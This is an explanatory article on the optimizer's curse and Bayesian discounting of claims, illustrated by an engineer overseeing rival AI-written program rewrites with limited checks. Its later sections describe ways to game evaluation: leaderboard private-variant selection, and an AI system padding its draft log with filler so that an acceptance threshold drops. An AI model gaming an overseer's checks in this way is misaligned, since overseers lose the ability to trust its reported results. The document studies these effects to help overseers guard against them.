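# The optimizer's curse when an overseer checks only the highest of several competing claims

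## Rival proposals, a default option and a limited number of checks

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is, on average, worth less than its estimate. This statistical effect is called the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even when every estimate is honest and unbiased. Two decision analysts, James Smith and Robert Winkler, named it in 2006, though oil engineers and economists had encountered closely related effects decades before. It affects anyone who chooses among forecasts, such as a firm ranking investment projects, a company bidding for drilling rights, or a person choosing between proposals from several AI systems without being able to examine them all.

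### The overseer's situation

Suppose a company runs a large data-processing job every night and asks five AI systems to rewrite the program so that it finishes sooner. Each system sends back code and an estimate of the hours it will save per night. The overseer, an engineer, can keep the old program, install one of the rewrites, or spend a day testing one before she decides. She doesn't have time to test all five. A laboratory choosing between research plans is in a similar position. It can continue its current work, adopt one of the plans, or run a pilot study first.

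A system's claim, $V$, is the value it states for its own proposal. The proposal's true value, $\mu$, is what it would be worth if the overseer adopted it. Both are measured as gains over the default, which is whatever the overseer does if she adopts nothing. Here the default is the old program, so its value is 0. A rewrite with $\mu = 2$ saves two hours a night, and one with $\mu = -1$ makes the job an hour slower. The error is $V - \mu$. A check is a resource-intensive investigation of one proposal. In the simplest case, used for now, it reveals $\mu$ exactly.

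An error does not imply bad faith. A system may have timed its rewrite on a small sample of the data, or on a machine with more memory than the one that runs the job.

The mean of a quantity is its average over many repetitions. The standard deviation measures how far a typical value lies from the mean. A normal distribution is a bell-shaped curve determined entirely by its mean and standard deviation. About two-thirds of its values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% lie within two. An estimate is unbiased if its error has mean zero, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the long run.

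The number of checks is the main constraint in this example, and arguably in AI work generally. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) argues that the generation of candidate answers has scaled up while the means of telling good ones from bad have not. The paper requires that a verifier's acceptances track the truth, that checking a candidate take far less work than producing one, and that a system trained against the verifier be unable to win approval for false claims. It argues that such verifiers exist only where there is a formal ground truth, as with proof-checking software, program execution or the rules of a game. The paper is partly a position statement and describes its experiments as deliberately minimal, so the broad version of its thesis rests more on argument than on measurement. Program execution doesn't fully solve the engineer's problem, because running a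 rewrite on last night's data shows only how it performs on that data, and a research plan can't be run at all.

A shortage of good checks does more harm when good proposals are rare. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models AI-driven discovery as a loop in which a system generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the system retrains on the accepted ones. As the easy discoveries run out, new valid results make up a smaller share of the candidates. A verifier that wrongly accepts a small, fixed fraction of the invalid candidates can then let in mistakes faster than discoveries. The engineer with a well-tuned program faces a similar problem, because few rewrites will improve it.

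### Winner's curse, post-decision surprise, optimizer's curse

The literature contains three names for disappointment after a choice. Writers sometimes use them interchangeably, but they differ in who is disappointed and in what each name refers to.

"Winner's curse" comes from the oil business. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining won virtually everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and the bill squeezed its budget for a couple of years. Management asked the research department for help. Ed Capen, who worked there, recalled in AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, what happened at a later sale. The researchers cut the bids by about 30 percent. Meanwhile the geologists had lowered their estimates of success and the geophysicists had shrunk their targets, each group unaware of what the others were doing, and the company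 ended up buying nothing. (An overseer who marks down claims that the systems have already marked down would make the same mistake.)

Capen, Clapp and Campbell analyzed bidding for oil tracts in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). Several companies want the same tract, and the oil under it is worth about the same to each of them, which economists call a common value. Their experts' estimates scatter around that value, some far too high and some far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid most and win. So even if a company's estimates are right on average over all the tracts it bids on, they tend to be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper in *Operations Research*, gives a formal model that supports this hypothesis and extends it to much more general conditions.

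Here the winning bidder is the one disappointed. The economist Richard Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, counts a bidder as cursed if the winning bid exceeds what the tract is worth, so that the firm loses money, or if the tract is worth less than the firm's experts had estimated. In the second, milder case, the firm may still make a profit, but a smaller one than it expected.

The highest of several claims can be too high even when nobody lies. In a classroom experiment that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which MBA students at Boston University bid on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was too low, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Nobody had misled the students about the contents, but the winner was whoever overestimated the jar's value the most, and lost about two dollars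 on average.

More rivals make the curse worse. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company should feel "ill" after winning a tract against 50 others. People adjust badly to added rivals. In auction experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, also covered in Thaler's survey, small groups of bidders earned about 65% of the profit that theory predicts for rational play. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction where theory predicted a gain of $4.68. In theory, bidders should become more cautious as their number grows, but the subjects bid more aggressively.

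Evidence from real lease sales is less clear. Walter Mead and two co-authors examined 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease in present value, with 62% of the tracts dry. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau reanalyzed the same sales with a lower discount rate and other changed assumptions, and found that the firms would have made money. But 12 of the 18 most active bidders in their data would have earned more by scaling down all their bids, and the median firm should have bid about two-thirds of what it did. This points to a winner's curse in Thaler's milder sense.

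"Post-decision surprise" is a broader term, unrelated to auctions. Smith and Winkler trace the underlying effect to a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on revenue estimates for capital projects, which describes it without naming it. Harrison and March introduced the phrase in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). The decision maker's surprise is the realized value minus the estimate, so a negative surprise is a disappointment and a positive one is a windfall. Any single decision can produce a surprise, whatever the cause, even a choice between two projects made by coin toss.

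Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision maker who takes value estimates at face value and selects the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank highest when its error is positive. They suggest that the curse may help explain why executives distrust the analyses they receive, since projects that repeatedly fall short of their forecasts make the estimates look padded. The estimates may be padded, but the shortfall would appear even if they weren't.

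In the optimizer's curse, the person disappointed is the one who chose. There need not be any rival bidders, and the options can differ in true value, as projects inside one firm do. The choice itself may still be sound. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimizer may be deciding well on the information available, and that the error is in the estimate of how much the decision will bring in. The engineer may be right to prefer the rewrite with the highest claim but wrong to promise her manager the claimed hours.

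A fourth term, the "satisficer's curse", is occasionally used. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) applies it to the overvaluation that follows when someone accepts any uncertain prospect whose estimate clears a positive threshold, without comparing prospects. It is relevant because an overseer with a default option looks for the highest claim and also requires it to clear a threshold.

The engineer's situation is partly like an auction, because the estimates come from rival parties, each with its own proposal. But an oil company that overestimates a tract bears the loss itself, which gives it a reason to bid below its estimate. When a system overestimates its rewrite and wins, the engineer bears the loss because she is left with the slow program. The systems therefore have less reason to be careful than the bidders do. The engineer would be disappointed even if the systems were honest.

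### Five systems and a default worth 0

To put numbers on the problem, let five systems make one proposal each. The true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Each claim equals the true value plus an independent error, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

$$V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \mu_i \sim N(-1,\,1), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0,\,1), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 5.$$

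The default is worth 0. The overseer knows these general facts, perhaps from past rounds, and sees the five claims but not the true values.

A mean of −1 makes most proposals worse than the default, which is a fair assumption for a program that engineers have tuned for years. Only about 16% of proposals beat the default. The claims include errors, so they vary more than the true values (their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41), and about 24% of them are above 0. With five systems, at least one claim beats the default in roughly three out of four rounds, but at least one proposal is actually better than the default in only 58% of rounds.

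The assumptions are generous to the systems. Each system is "honest" in the sense that it reports the number its own evaluation gave, without exaggeration but also without allowing for the fact that most proposals fail. This number is often negative, which amounts to advising against the system's own proposal. Few real systems would submit such claims, but the example keeps them so that there are always five rivals. Independent errors are the most doubtful simplification, because five copies of one model, all timed on the same unrepresentative data, would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

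One round with invented numbers shows how things can go, with values in hours saved per night:

| System | True value $\mu$ | Error | Claim $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.6 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| B | −0.2 | +1.3 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| E | −2.4 | −0.6 | −3.0 |

The errors sum to zero, so on average the five claims are neither too high nor too low. The highest claim is B's, a saving of over an hour a night. If the overseer installs B without checking it, the job runs 12 minutes slower than before. If she checks B first, she keeps the old program, and the day of testing has brought no saving. C would have saved 18 minutes a night, but its claim was too low and fell below the default, so an overseer who checks only the highest claim never checks C.

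The rule examined here is that the overseer checks only the highest claim, and only if it is above 0. This is an obvious way to use a single check. The economics of costly verification offers a better argument for a similar rule, the favored-agent mechanism, because rivals who could exaggerate gain nothing by doing so under it. That theory assumes each rival knows what its own proposal is worth. The five systems here do not, so they can make honest mistakes. What goes wrong with the rule when the highest claim is high partly because of error?

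## Why the highest claim is too high on average

A claim can rank first because the rewrite behind it is good, because its error happens to be large and positive, or both. The engineer sees only the claim, so she can't tell how much each contributed. But she can work out the winning claim's average error.

### The proof

Smith and Winkler prove this for any set of options with unbiased estimates. The chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The two may differ.

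1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because the decision maker picked the highest.
2. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, because the estimates are unbiased.
3. The best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value, because no option is worth more.

It follows that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. With $c$ for the chosen option, $b$ for the best one, and $E$ for the average over many repeated estimates of the same options:

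$$E[V_c] \;\ge\; E[V_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; E[\mu_c].$$

In the round with invented numbers, B was chosen with a claim of 1.1, above C's claim of −0.2. C was the best option, with a true value of 0.3, above B's −0.2. The equality in the middle holds only on average, and in that round C's claim was half an hour too low.

Even when each option's estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option can be too high on average, because the overseer's choice depends on the errors. Which option is actually best doesn't depend on the errors, so the estimate for that option is still right on average. The proof therefore starts from the best option.

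Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the same proof in two inequalities, neither of which requires normal errors, independent errors or equally accurate estimates. modsimopt's blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average disappointment is positive unless the decision maker is certain to choose the best option. The proof doesn't give the size of the disappointment, which depends on the number of options, the accuracy of the estimates and how much the options differ.

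### Options of equal value

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each worth exactly 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error because every option is worth 0. This average is proportional to the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation were two hours, the highest estimate would be 1.7 hours too high on average.

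The disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to an AI textbook by Russell and Norvig quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

These figures are values of the expected maximum, written $\kappa$, which is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (a standard normal distribution). John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula for the average of any ranked draw. For the largest one it becomes

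$$\kappa_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $x$. The product $\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ describes one draw landing at $x$ while the other $n-1$ fall below it. The factor $n$ appears because any of the draws could be the largest.

| Number of draws $n$ | $\kappa$ |
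|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

A table from the University of Washington lists $\kappa$ for up to 39 draws. Its entry for three draws, .34628, must be a misprint for .84628, because it is lower than the entry for two. For larger numbers, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen methods and finds that a polynomial in the logarithm of $n$ works well up to about 800 draws. The popular shortcut $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ is much too high for small $n$, giving 1.67 for four draws instead of 1.03.

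Smith and Winkler call equal true values the worst case, in a sense, because the options would be indistinguishable even with perfect estimates. The oil companies were in this case when they bid for a tract that was worth the same to all of them.

### Options of different value

When the options differ in value, the best one tends to have the highest claim because of its value rather than a favorable error, so the bias shrinks. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$, again with errors that have a standard deviation of 1.

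The disappointment figures that Smith and Winkler published in 2006 were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to the problem, and they published new figures in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007). The original probabilities of choosing the best option were correct.

| Separation $\Delta$ | Disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
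|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A separation as large as the standard deviation of the errors removes a little over a third of the bias, not about three-quarters, as the figures printed in 2006 imply. Ben-Haim's notes reproduce the 2006 page without the correction, so the wrong figures are still in circulation.

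At a separation of 1, the decision maker picks the best option almost three times out of four but still overestimates the value of its choice by more than half a standard deviation on average. The best option is most likely to win when its error is positive, and a worse option can win only if its error exceeds the best option's by more than the difference in their true values.

### A formula for the overstatement

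An overseer doesn't know the proposals' true values, but she may know roughly how much those values vary. Suppose the true values are normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $e$, and all of them are independent. We can then derive the overstatement, the average amount by which the highest claim exceeds the proposal's true value, in three steps.

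The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The claims therefore have variance $s^2+e^2$, and the highest of $n$ claims averages

$$E[V_c] = m + \kappa\sqrt{s^2+e^2}.$$

Next, take a claim above $m$. Part of its distance from $m$ reflects a good proposal and part reflects error. For normal distributions, the expected error is the distance times the errors' share of the total variance, $e^2/(s^2+e^2)$. The rivals' claims don't change this, because they contain no information about this claim's error.

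Multiplying that fraction by the winner's average distance above $m$ gives

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}\times\kappa\sqrt{s^2+e^2} = \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa.$$

The rest of the distance is real, so the winner's true value averages $m + \kappa\, s^2/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$.

If all proposals are equally good, $s$ is 0 and the formula reduces to $e\kappa$, which is 0.85 in the three-option example. If the claims are perfectly accurate, $e$ is 0 and the overstatement disappears.

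Hu and Tang (2026) derive the same result in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* for programs in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best. They note that the formula for the winner's true advantage is the breeder's equation, which geneticists have used since the 1930s. A farmer who breeds from the tallest plants gets offspring that are taller than average but shorter than their parents, because some of the parents owed their height to good soil. Similarly, an engineer who picks the highest claim keeps only the part of the advantage that comes from the rewrite itself.

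In the running example, $m$ is −1, $s$ and $e$ are both 1, and $\kappa$ for five systems is 1.16. The top claim therefore averages +0.64 hours a night and its true gain averages −0.18, an overstatement of 0.82. An engineer who always installed the top-ranked rewrite would expect to save nearly 40 minutes a night but would lose about 11 on average. These averages include rounds in which all five claims are below 0, and they change if she considers only claims that beat the default.

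The top claim is too high in five rounds out of six. (When $s$ and $e$ are equal, the winner's error is negative only if one extra draw from the same distribution as the claims would have beaten all five of them. Each of the six draws is equally likely to be the highest, so this happens one time in six.)

If the systems halved their errors, so that $e$ were 0.5, the overstatement would drop from 0.82 to 0.26. The winner's true gain would also rise to +0.04, because the ranking would be better.

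The formula assumes that all the claims are equally accurate. When they aren't, the least accurate ones are chosen too often. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but a roll of two 20-sided dice has shifted each of their labels up or down, and the highest is now 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. When claims are equally accurate, the engineer is right to prefer the highest one, and only her forecast is too high. In this example the choice is also wrong, which is one reason to discount claims before comparing them.

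### Errors that the claims share

The running example also assumes independent errors. Smith and Winkler show why this matters using two options of equal value, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the highest estimate usually overstates the value. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the highest estimate is right on average.

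A shared error raises or lowers all the claims equally, so it can't affect which one is highest. Hu and Tang therefore split the error into a part common to all candidates and a part specific to each. In the formula above, $e$ is only the specific part, and the average of the shared part is added to the result. If half of the error variance in the running example were shared, the overstatement would fall from 0.82 to 0.47.

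The shared part of the error vanishes from the average only if it is as often negative as positive. If all five systems time their rewrites on a machine with more memory than the one that runs the nightly job, they may all overestimate the saving every night, which raises every claim by the full amount of that error. Comparing the claims won't reveal it.

### More rivals

With twenty systems instead of five, $\kappa$ rises from 1.16 to 1.87. The top claim then averages +1.64 hours, while the true gain of the system that made it averages +0.32 hours, an overstatement of 1.32 hours. Both the true gain and the overstatement are larger than with five systems.

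Going from five systems to twenty increases $\kappa$, which raises the top claim by one hour. Half an hour of that is real improvement and half an hour is additional error. The split is even because $s$ and $e$ are equal. If the errors were twice as large as the spread in true values, only a fifth of the increase would be real.

In this example, the top-ranked rewrite is better than the old program on average only when at least eight systems compete. With fewer, an overseer who always adopted the highest claim without checking it would do better to keep the old program.

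More rivals hurt a bidder in an oil auction because they strengthen the winner's curse and, as Thaler notes, she must bid more to beat them. Rivals don't add any oil, but a new AI system adds a proposal that may be better than the others. The overseer therefore gains from competition as long as the proposals really differ and she doesn't assume the highest claim is accurate.

Each added system raises $\kappa$ by less than the one before. Going from 5 to 20 systems adds 0.70, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.64. With more systems, the highest claim is also less likely to belong to the best proposal. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* discusses this problem for any two imperfectly correlated measures, such as two exams taken by the same applicants. As the number of applicants grows, the chance that one person comes top in both exams falls toward zero, although the top scorer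 in the first still tends to do well in the second.

### Drafts the overseer never sees

So far each system has written one proposal. A system may instead write 100 drafts, estimate the saving from each, and submit the draft with the highest estimate. It can report that estimate without exaggerating, and the overseer still sees only five claims.

If all five systems do this, and the drafts vary independently as single proposals did, the winning claim is the highest of 500. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that works for samples of up to 100 million, $\kappa \approx (0.2069\,\ln(\ln n)+0.942)^4$. For 500 draws, $\kappa$ is about 3.04. The top claim averages 3.3 hours and its true gain averages 1.15, an overstatement of 2.15. An overseer who treated the top claim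 as the highest of only five would expect an overstatement of 0.82.

The losing claims are also too high. The average submitted claim is 2.55 hours for a rewrite that saves 0.77, because each system has already chosen the rewrite with its highest estimate. *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani et al., 2026) describes the same problem in policy evaluation, where analysts use one estimated model both to choose a policy and to predict how well it will do. Choosing this way favors policies the model overrates, and the prediction repeats the same errors.

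In this example, drafting raises the winner's true gain from −0.18 to 1.15, which helps the engineer far more than an accurate forecast of a bad rewrite would. But the improvement depends on real differences between the drafts. If a system's 100 drafts were trivial variants of one program, all with the same true value, choosing the highest estimate would raise the claim by about 2.5 hours without improving the program.

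Hidden selection has occurred on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. Their simulations and experiments on the leaderboard show that a company can raise its rating by choosing the best-scoring of several variants. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team recommends that the organizers publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for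 example to three.

The 500 in the running example is an upper limit on the number of independent proposals, because drafts from one system resemble one another. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied language models that search for stock-trading strategies by proposing one, testing it on historical prices and revising it. A hundred trials were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones. If program drafts overlapped as much, five systems with 100 drafts each would be equivalent to 30 to 40 independent proposals, and the overstatement would be about 1.5, still almost twice the figure for five. Trading strategies may be a poor guide to program drafts, so an overseer would have to measure the overlap for her own systems.

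The overseer would also need to know how many drafts there were. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), another study of trading strategies, takes the equivalent count from a log of every distinct evaluation the search performed, rather than from the researcher's estimate. She could ask for a similar log that includes the drafts a system discarded.

Even when the log is complete, a system can make the test easier to pass by adding mediocre drafts. Gençay requires a candidate to clear a threshold meant to estimate the score that luck alone would produce. The threshold is the standard deviation of all the scores so far multiplied by $\kappa$, which grows with the number of trials. One more mediocre draft raises $\kappa$ slightly but reduces the standard deviation by more, so the threshold drops. A system that added 100 exactly average drafts to a log of 100 would lower the threshold by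 almost a quarter without improving its best draft. Gençay proposes either a minimum standard deviation, fixed in advance, or a rule that the threshold may never fall. Neither fully removes the incentive to pad the log. Under the second rule, a system that already has a good candidate still has a mild reason to submit filler instead of exploring, because bold drafts could permanently raise the threshold.

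Systems can avoid most of this overstatement by estimating twice. The modsimopt post shows that if someone chooses an option using one set of estimates and values it using a second, independent set, the second estimate is right on average. A system could pick its best draft on Monday's data, time it again on Tuesday's, and report only the second result. The five claims would then be unbiased again, however many drafts each system tried, and only the overseer's choice among the five would cause overstatement.

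## How much to discount a claim before comparing it

The overseer could correct the top claim by subtracting the average overstatement, which is 0.82 hours in the running example. Her forecasts would then be right on average, but single forecasts could be far off. A winning claim of 3 hours contains 2 hours of error on average, while a winning claim of −0.5 contains only a quarter of an hour. Subtracting after the choice also can't help if she chose the wrong proposal, as in the example with the boxes of coins. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each claim separately before comparing them.

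### Moving each claim toward the average

The overseer starts with a prior distribution, or prior, which describes how the true values of such proposals usually vary, based on what she knew before any claims arrived. She also describes how accurate the claims tend to be. She then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from new evidence, to calculate the average true value of each proposal given its claim. She ranks the proposals by this average, which is the discounted claim.

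When the true values and the errors are both normal, the discounted claim is

$$\hat\mu = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(V-m),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true values and $e$ is the standard deviation of the errors, as before. The fraction is a weight between 0 and 1. It is the share of the variation in claims that comes from real differences between proposals. If the errors are much larger than the differences between proposals, the weight is close to 0 and the discounted claim stays near $m$ whatever the system claims.

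In the running example the weight is one half, so the discounted claim is $-0.5 + 0.5V$. System B's claim of 1.1 hours shrinks to 0.05 hours, or three minutes a night. B's rewrite makes the job 12 minutes slower, so the discounted claim is still 15 minutes too high, compared with 78 minutes before discounting. The other four claims also move halfway toward −1, and the order stays the same because all five claims are equally reliable.

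The discount can look excessive when judged by rewrites that truly save two hours. Their raw claims are right on average, while their discounted claims average only half an hour. But among all rewrites with a *claim* of two hours, the true saving averages half an hour, so the discounted claim is right on average and the raw claim is 1.5 hours too high. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) explains this symmetry. The overseer knows the claim but not the true saving, so she needs the average over rewrites with the same claim. About one claim in 60 is two hours or more, but only about one rewrite in 740 saves that much, so most of those claims come from weaker rewrites whose savings were overestimated.

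### Why the average disappointment disappears

modsimopt gives a short proof. For any set of claims, a proposal's discounted claim is the average true value of a proposal in that position. The overseer makes her choice from the claims alone, so choosing adds no information that the discount hasn't already used. Whichever proposal $c$ she picks,

$$E[\mu_c \mid V_1,\dots,V_n] = \hat\mu_c,$$

and her average surprise is zero. In the running example the top claim's discounted value averages −0.18, which is exactly what the top-ranked rewrite is worth on average.

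The same equation shows that discounting never worsens the choice on average. Because discounted claims match true values on average, choosing the proposal with the highest discounted claim does at least as well, on average, as any other rule that uses only the claims.

Discounting makes the overseer cautious. In the running example the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the claims 1.41 and the discounted claims only 0.71, so she will rarely forecast a spectacular result. Tran's (2017) master's thesis, *Bayesian-adjusted Estimates in Project Selection*, compares managers who discount their estimates with managers who don't. When fewer than half of the proposed projects are worthwhile, those who discount fund too few projects and those who don't fund too many. The running example fits this pattern. 16% of rewrites are better than the old program, but 24% have raw claims above it and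 only 8% have discounted claims above it. Projects chosen after discounting perform better on average, but a smaller share of them turn out to be big wins. Someone who cares only about the average loses nothing by this. A venture fund that depends on rare successes might see it differently, although it would do better to state that preference openly than to satisfy it by believing inflated forecasts.

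### Two claims of unequal reliability

Suppose system F times its rewrite on a full copy of the nightly data, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 hours. System G times its rewrite on a small sample, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 hours. Both draw their proposals from the same population as before, with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. F claims 1.2 hours and G claims 2.5.

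| System | Claim | Error s.d. | Weight | Discounted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | −1 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 0.76 |
| G | 2.5 | 2 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | −1 + 0.2 × 3.5 = −0.30 |

G's claim is more than twice F's, but the engineer expects G's rewrite to slow the job down and should prefer F's. G would have to claim 7.8 hours for the engineer to rate the two rewrites equally.

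If F and G compete every night and the engineer always installs the rewrite with the higher raw claim, she will expect to break even but will lose 41 minutes a night. If she installs the one with the higher discounted claim, she will lose 36 minutes a night and will know it in advance. Discounting saves her only five minutes a night through better choices. Its main benefit is that she can see that both options are, on average, worse than keeping the old program.

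The prior can also differ between systems. If one system only adjusts settings, and such adjustments have never changed the running time by more than a few minutes, the overseer should discount its claim of an hour's change almost entirely, however carefully the system measured it.

### Does it matter how many rivals a claim has beaten?

The formula for the discounted claim doesn't include the number of rivals, so the overseer should discount a claim of 1.64 hours to 0.32 hours whether it beat four others or nineteen. This seems to conflict with the previous section, where more rivals meant more overstatement.

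The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to the puzzle in 1994. Classical statistics requires an allowance when someone picks out a result after looking at the data, while Bayesian statistics requires none, because its calculation already uses all the data. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrated this with simulated tests of ten drugs at a time. The true effects had a variance of 1 and the measurements had an error variance of 4, so the weight on each measurement should be 0.2. He recorded one drug at random in each of 500 runs, and the drug with the highest measurement in each of another 500. When he fitted a line to each group to predict the true effect from the measurement, the slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measurements and higher true effects on average, but a given measurement predicted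 about the same true effect in both groups.

Senn's explanation is that a prior contains a great deal of information. In a later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), he compares it to having seen the true effects of thousands of treatments, next to which the other nine drugs in the test are "paltry". An engineer who knows that rewrites average −1 with a standard deviation of 1 already knows what ordinary rivals look like. The formula uses that knowledge to adjust every claim, so seeing four rivals, or nineteen, adds nothing.

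The overstatement in the previous section is an average over rounds, and it grows with the number of rivals because the winning claim does. With five systems, the top claim averages 0.64 and the overseer should take off 0.82. With twenty, it averages 1.64 and she should take off 1.32. In both cases, she should take off half the distance between the claim and −1.

The discount also helps when the overseer doesn't know that systems chose their claims from several drafts. When each of five systems submitted the best of 100 independent drafts, the top claim averaged 3.3 hours and its true gain averaged 1.15 hours. The formula gives the same gain, $-0.5 + 0.5 \times 3.3 = 1.15$.

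As before, this holds only if the drafts differ. Senn's post gives a counterexample in which someone takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten batches of 20 and reports the highest batch average. A Bayesian has to allow for that selection, because all ten batches carry information about the same quantity. The engineer faces the same problem if a system times one average rewrite 100 times and reports the best run. The system will claim a saving of about 1.5 hours and the formula will reduce this to 15 minutes, but the rewrite will make the job an hour slower. She still needs the log of drafts, mainly to learn whether the system was trying different rewrites or timing the same one repeatedly.

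### When rivals' claims do carry information

The overseer can ignore the number of rivals when setting the discount only if the overseer knows the average quality of proposals and the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the average varies from night to night, perhaps because a recent change to the data has made the old program easy to improve. High rival claims are then evidence that the night's proposals are good, which makes the top claim more credible. Senn gives a formula for this case, and *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) extends his analysis to an exact expression for the selection bias.

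Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the systems all time their rewrites on the same unrepresentative data, high rival claims suggest that they are all overestimating, which makes the top claim less credible. For this case, Hu and Tang derive a discounted claim that depends on the average of the rivals' claims and the number of rivals.

The two formulas give the following discounted values for system B's claim of 1.1 hours. The first column of figures is based on the rivals' claims from the invented round, which averaged about −1.5, and the second on a hypothetical average of +0.5.

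| What the five systems have in common | Rivals average −1.5 | Rivals average +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Half the variance of the true values | −0.30 | 0.38 |
| Half the variance of the errors | 0.40 | −0.28 |

The overseer can't tell from the claims alone which row she is in, because a shared component of quality and an equally large shared component of error produce the same distribution of claims, however many rounds she observes. To distinguish them, she needs true values from past rounds.

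Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical model for decision makers who are unsure of the average $m$. The model gives $m$ its own prior and moves each estimate toward a blend of the overall prior mean and the average of the current estimates. Gelman points out that he and two colleagues reached the same remedy independently in a 2007 paper. Smith and Winkler considered a single choice among many options that differed in reliability, while his paper considered a long series of choices between two options each. Gelman sees both as cases of one general principle. His paper also offered an alternative to the hierarchical model, the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model to estimate the bias.

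### When the prior is wrong

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted estimates still rest on prior estimates and might at worst hide old mistakes. That is true, but taking the raw claims at face value also assumes a prior. The formula leaves claims unchanged only as $s$ grows without limit, so an overseer who doesn't adjust them is treating a saving of 1,000 hours a night as no less plausible beforehand than a saving of one. A prior based on her own rough guess at the average and spread could hardly be worse.

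A bad prior can still cause large errors. Suppose the engineer gets the mean right but thinks the standard deviation of the true values is 2 instead of 1. Her weight is then 0.8 instead of 0.5. With five systems, she forecasts a saving of 0.32 hours from the top-ranked rewrite, which on average loses 0.18. With twenty, she forecasts 1.11 hours and gets 0.32. Her error grows from about 0.5 hours to almost 0.8 because the wrong weight multiplies the top claim's distance from the mean, which increases with the number of rivals. A mistake in $m$ is less harmful. If she sets it half an hour too high but uses the correct weight, every forecast is 15 minutes too high, however many systems compete.

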